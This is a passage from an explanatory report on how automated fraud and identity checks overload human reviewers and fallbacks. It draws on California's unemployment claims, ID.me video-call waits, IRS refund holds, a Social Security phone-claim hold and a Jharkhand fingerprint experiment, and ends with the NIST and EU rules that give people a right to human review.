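The manager can distinguish a threshold change from an attack by having the best reviewers examine 200 randomly chosen cases. The sample would contain about two forgeries after a threshold change and about 100 after an attack, so even reviewers who missed half of the forgeries could tell the difference.

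Approving everyone but limiting their accounts is often better than any of the three. If the bank could lose at most £500 on each new account, approving the whole backlog would risk £40,000 after a threshold change but £2 million after an attack. A bank shouldn't do this automatically whenever the queue gets long, though, because a fraudster could then flood the queue with crude forgeries to get better ones through unchecked.

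Managers can also tell staff to work faster, which is tempting because every case still officially gets a human review. To clear 1,800 cases a day, the team would have to spend 44% less time on each, and people under time pressure rely more on the software's result.

### California runs out of reviewers

California's unemployment office, the Employment Development Department, was overwhelmed months before it stopped the 1.1 million claims. Richardson and Pahlka, whom the governor sent to help, report in *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations* (2020) that each day during one week in August 2020, the department received about 60,000 online claims and sent 24,147 of them to staff. The staff had never cleared more than 2,400 in a day. An experienced employee could process 24 claims a day, so keeping up would have taken about 1,000 experienced employees.

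Identity checks accounted for 78% of the claims sent to staff. A claim could be sent to them because the applicant gave a middle initial that was missing from federal records. Of 183,167 identity cases over three months, staff judged only 804 people, or 0.44%, to be impostors. Fraud may have been more common than that, because a fraudster with a stolen Social Security number could pass the automated check and never reach a reviewer. But the low rate suggests that the flags were sending staff the wrong claims.

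Richardson and Pahlka advised the department to switch off the least useful flags until it had a better identity check. Managers hesitated because they thought it was wrong to relax fraud controls when fraud seemed to be rising. According to Richardson and Pahlka, the delay sent hundreds of thousands more claims to staff who couldn't process them.

Their main remedy was to buy automated identity proofing from the company ID.me, which they expected to remove about 78% of the manual work. At August's volume, that would still have left roughly 5,400 claims a day, more than twice what staff had ever managed. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency (2020) announced that the most experienced employees would move from phone lines and training to the oldest claims. This made sense for those claims but left less help for everyone else. The California State Auditor later found that the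 department had not planned its staffing for further surges.

### Payments stopped first, checked later

In December 2020 the department had a fraud consultant review nearly 10 million pandemic claims, using software that belonged to a subsidiary of Thomson Reuters, according to KPBS (2022). The software flagged 1.1 million claims, and the department stopped paying them without warning. California's Legislative Analyst's Office reports that claimants had to prove their identity through a new online service, and that the 600,000 who turned out to be legitimate went several weeks without benefits.

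At most 45% of the flags were right, and the true share could be lower because some of the other 500,000 claimants may have been honest people who gave up or never understood what they had to do. Although 45% is much better than the 8% in the earlier example of a million checks, the state treated each flag as a reason to stop someone's income. The Legislative Analyst's Office suggests the state could have given people 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped the money.

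The department also rejected people by default. It disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four during the pandemic, almost always because it had not received or processed identity documents in time. Each field office had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1% of callers to the call centres reached an employee. Judges overturned 78% of the decisions that claimants appealed, but only about 200,000 people appealed, roughly 6% of those disqualified. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than average, so the 78% can't be applied to everyone, but even a much lower rate would mean that the department wrongly cut off very many people.

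Another overloaded fallback made matters worse for Californians who received their benefits on Bank of America prepaid cards. When customers reported fraudulent transactions, US law required the bank to investigate promptly. *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), describes how the bank instead used a simple automated filter that froze accounts. Customers spent hours on hold, day after day, and couldn't report fraud online or at a branch. The bank often sent them to the unemployment office to verify their identity, although it knew the office was overwhelmed.

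The filter ran from 28 September 2020 to 8 June 2021, according to the CFPB's July 2022 consent order (CFPB, 2022). More than a year after it was switched off, two regulators fined the bank a total of $225 million and required it to compensate customers. This was too late to help a person who couldn't buy food in January 2021 and needed someone to answer the phone.

### Nine hours to reach a video reviewer

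California had chosen ID.me to reduce its manual work, but ID.me needed human reviewers too. Its software couldn't verify 10% to 15% of users, so the company sent them to a video call with an employee. If the people behind California's 1.1 million stopped claims had needed calls at that rate, they would have added 110,000 to 165,000 calls.

*Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022) reports that in April 2021 the average wait for a call was at least four hours in 14 of 21 states. The table gives some of the monthly averages, in minutes, from company records the subcommittee published. These averages count only the time after an applicant had uploaded all the necessary documents.

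| State | March 2021 | April | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota | 94 | 575 | 153 | 29 | 3 |
| California | 114 | 281 | 171 | 37 | 3 |
| Texas | 159 | 253 | 146 | 32 | 3 |
| Florida | 137 | 249 | 153 | 28 | 2 |
| New Jersey | 23 | 6 | 12 | 30 | 3 |
| Mississippi | 15 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 2 |

Waits in most states rose and fell together, which suggests they shared a pool of reviewers. A shared human fallback can therefore create the same problem as a shared detector, because a surge in a few large states can delay people everywhere. California's average wait rose from 123 minutes in December 2020 to 252 in January 2021, just after the state stopped the 1.1 million claims. Average waits in Texas and Florida also rose, but by less.

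ID.me had also stopped letting people book appointments, saying they were "hindering efficiency". That may have kept its reviewers busier, but applicants then had to stay online for hours. About 15% of American adults had no smartphone in 2021 and 23% had no computer, and someone borrowing a computer at a public library can't easily wait four hours for a call.

The subcommittee attributes New Jersey's short waits to a contract with a second company that verified people in person. This is plausible because a second route takes some people out of the queue. But Mississippi had a shorter wait in April, and New Jersey's advantage over the larger states had disappeared by June. The comparison is too weak to show how much the in-person option helped.

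### Tax refunds on hold

If its filters flag a tax return as possibly filed by an identity thief, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sends the taxpayer a letter explaining how to verify their identity and holds the refund until they do. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026), an independent office within the IRS, published these results for the 2026 filing season, up to 18 April.

| What happened to the return | Number |
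|---|---|
| Held for a possible identity theft | 2.6 million |
| Released after the taxpayer verified it | 887,000 |
| Released using the IRS's own records | 269,000 |
| Confirmed as identity theft | 59,000 |
| Still unresolved | About 1.4 million |

The Taxpayer Advocate Service says the filters have long had high false-alarm rates but gives no rate for 2026. Based on the published numbers, false alarms could have made up anywhere from 44% of the holds, if every unresolved return was fraudulent, to 98%, if every one was genuine. About 95% of the resolved cases were legitimate, but fraud is probably more common among the unresolved cases because identity thieves have little reason to answer a letter.

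The holds stop some fraud. The IRS blocked $565 million in possible improper payments, so dropping the check altogether would be expensive. But honest taxpayers who get a letter they don't understand often can't reach anyone by phone. These taxpayers and others made 2.4 million calls to the verification line in the 2026 season, and staff answered 19% of them, after an average wait of 20 minutes. In the previous season, staff answered 27% of 1.9 million calls, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Review of the 2025 Filing Season* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of IRS Refunds Stuck in Backlog Over ID Theft Concerns* (2025) reports that about 1.5 million requests for verification had received no response by the end of that season.

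Confirmed victims wait much longer. If a thief has already filed in a victim's name, the IRS rejects the victim's own return, and she has to file on paper with a sworn statement. More than 500,000 victims were waiting in April 2026, and the average case took 600 days, down from 676 two years earlier. The unit handling these cases had the equivalent of 1,321 full-time employees, but during the filing season they spent 15% of their hours answering phones.

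One change helped without adding staff. The IRS used its own records to release 269,000 returns without contacting the taxpayer, up from 24,000 the year before. A bank could similarly compare flagged applications with official records before sending them to reviewers, so that honest customers don't have to wait for a person to clear them.

### Two suspected frauds in 110,000 claims

In April 2025, the US Social Security Administration, which pays state pensions and disability benefits, began holding each telephone claim for three days to check it for fraud. The checks found two claims out of more than 110,000 that were very likely to be fraudulent, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025). They also slowed retirement claim processing by 25%. An internal document quoted in Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud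 at SSA — and found almost none* (2025) called the result a "degradation of public service".

If the agency held every claim for the full three days, it imposed 165,000 days of delay for each suspected fraud. The check may have missed other frauds or deterred some people from trying, so the two suspected frauds are not a full count. But it would have to deter an enormous amount of fraud to justify that delay.

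The agency had justified its tougher telephone rules by saying that about 40% of direct deposit fraud involves someone calling to change bank details (Fortune, 2025). That figure doesn't show what share of callers are fraudsters, and it covers changes to bank details, not new claims. The agency could have tested the check on a sample of claims before delaying all of them. It ended the hold after about a month and told AARP, which represents older Americans, that it would flag only the cases most likely to be fraudulent.

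### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

None of these cases shows what would have happened without the stricter check. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) reports a randomised experiment that tested this in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India where households buy subsidised grain from licensed shops. The government introduced fingerprint checks in randomly chosen areas before others, in a programme covering about 15 million people. To collect their rations, households needed a national identity number linked to their ration card.

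The fingerprint checks did not reduce the amount of grain that went missing before it reached households. They made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household. For households that had not already linked an identity number, the value of food received fell by 10%.

A fingerprint can show who came to the shop but not whether the shopkeeper handed over the full ration. The government later used the electronic sales records to reduce deliveries to shops that should still have had grain in stock. Much less grain then went missing, but households also received significantly less, because shopkeepers could pass some of the shortage on to their customers. This second change wasn't randomised, so the evidence that it caused both effects is weaker.

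The experiment is the strongest evidence that a stricter identity check can exclude legitimate people without reducing the losses it is meant to prevent. However, it didn't test AI, deepfakes or human review, and ration shops differ from banks.

### Which fallbacks hold up?

Spare staff are the most reliable protection against a surge, but they look wasteful in normal times. For the 2025 tax season, the IRS set a service target of 85% for its main phone lines, using a measure that excludes calls routed to automated voice systems. Its staff spent more than a million hours waiting for calls, and callers waited three minutes on average. For 2026, the IRS lowered the target to 70%. Idle time fell to about 333,000 hours, but the average wait rose to eight minutes and staff answered two million fewer calls. Work that needed manual processing also rose from 9 million items to 10.5 million. The IRS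 had fewer employees in 2026, so the lower target explains only part of these changes. Banks could avoid some of the waste by training staff from other departments to review cases, as aircraft carrier crews learn one another's jobs, if those departments aren't busy at the same time.

In-person verification helps people who can't verify online, but it also needs staff. The number of fully staffed IRS walk-in centres fell from 102 to 42 in a year. A bank has the same problem if it closes branches while telling rejected applicants to visit one.

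Provisional access works best when the potential harm is small or reversible. The Legislative Analyst's Office suggests that California could have made provisional payments while documents waited for processing. A bank can open an account that receives wages but can't borrow or send large sums, and an insurer can pay the undisputed part of a claim. Provisional access is riskier for an employer, because a new engineer with access to the company's code can do serious damage within minutes, as KnowBe4's impostor tried to. Delaying the start date is safer. None of these cases tested provisional access experimentally, so the argument for it is mainly that limiting access limits the possible loss.

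### The right to a person

Under NIST's guidelines, which US federal agencies follow, a firm that offers trusted referees for unusual cases must have written policies for them, train them and tell the public that they are available. Firms must also provide a complaints process that is easy to find and use, and assess whether it resolves problems. Staff must be able to override decisions made by automated support systems.

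These rules would help someone with an unusual document, but they don't guarantee a quick answer. People in North Dakota waited more than nine hours for one of ID.me's video reviewers, whom the company called trusted referees.

EU law gives individuals a more direct right. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a firm can't make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects by automated means alone unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

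A bank may not be able to avoid this by having a supplier produce the score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could well apply to an identity supplier's fraud score, although the case concerned credit.

From July 2027, the EU's anti-money-laundering rules go further. They require meaningful human intervention, and also let a customer ask for an explanation of an automated decision and challenge it. Neither right applies to anything connected with a report of suspicious activity, which the bank must keep secret. A customer suspected of using a deepfake may therefore learn less than one who failed because of a blurred photograph.

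Under the data protection rules, firms normally have a month to respond to a request, and can take two more if requests are complex or numerous. That is long enough for the team in the queue example to clear its 8,000 cases, but it is a long time for someone to go without an account to receive wages. The right to contest a refusal also depends on people knowing that a machine refused them and how to object. In California, about 94% of disqualified claimants never appealed, so a right to contest protected very few of them. The state would have done better to keep paying claimants while it worked through its unopened mail.
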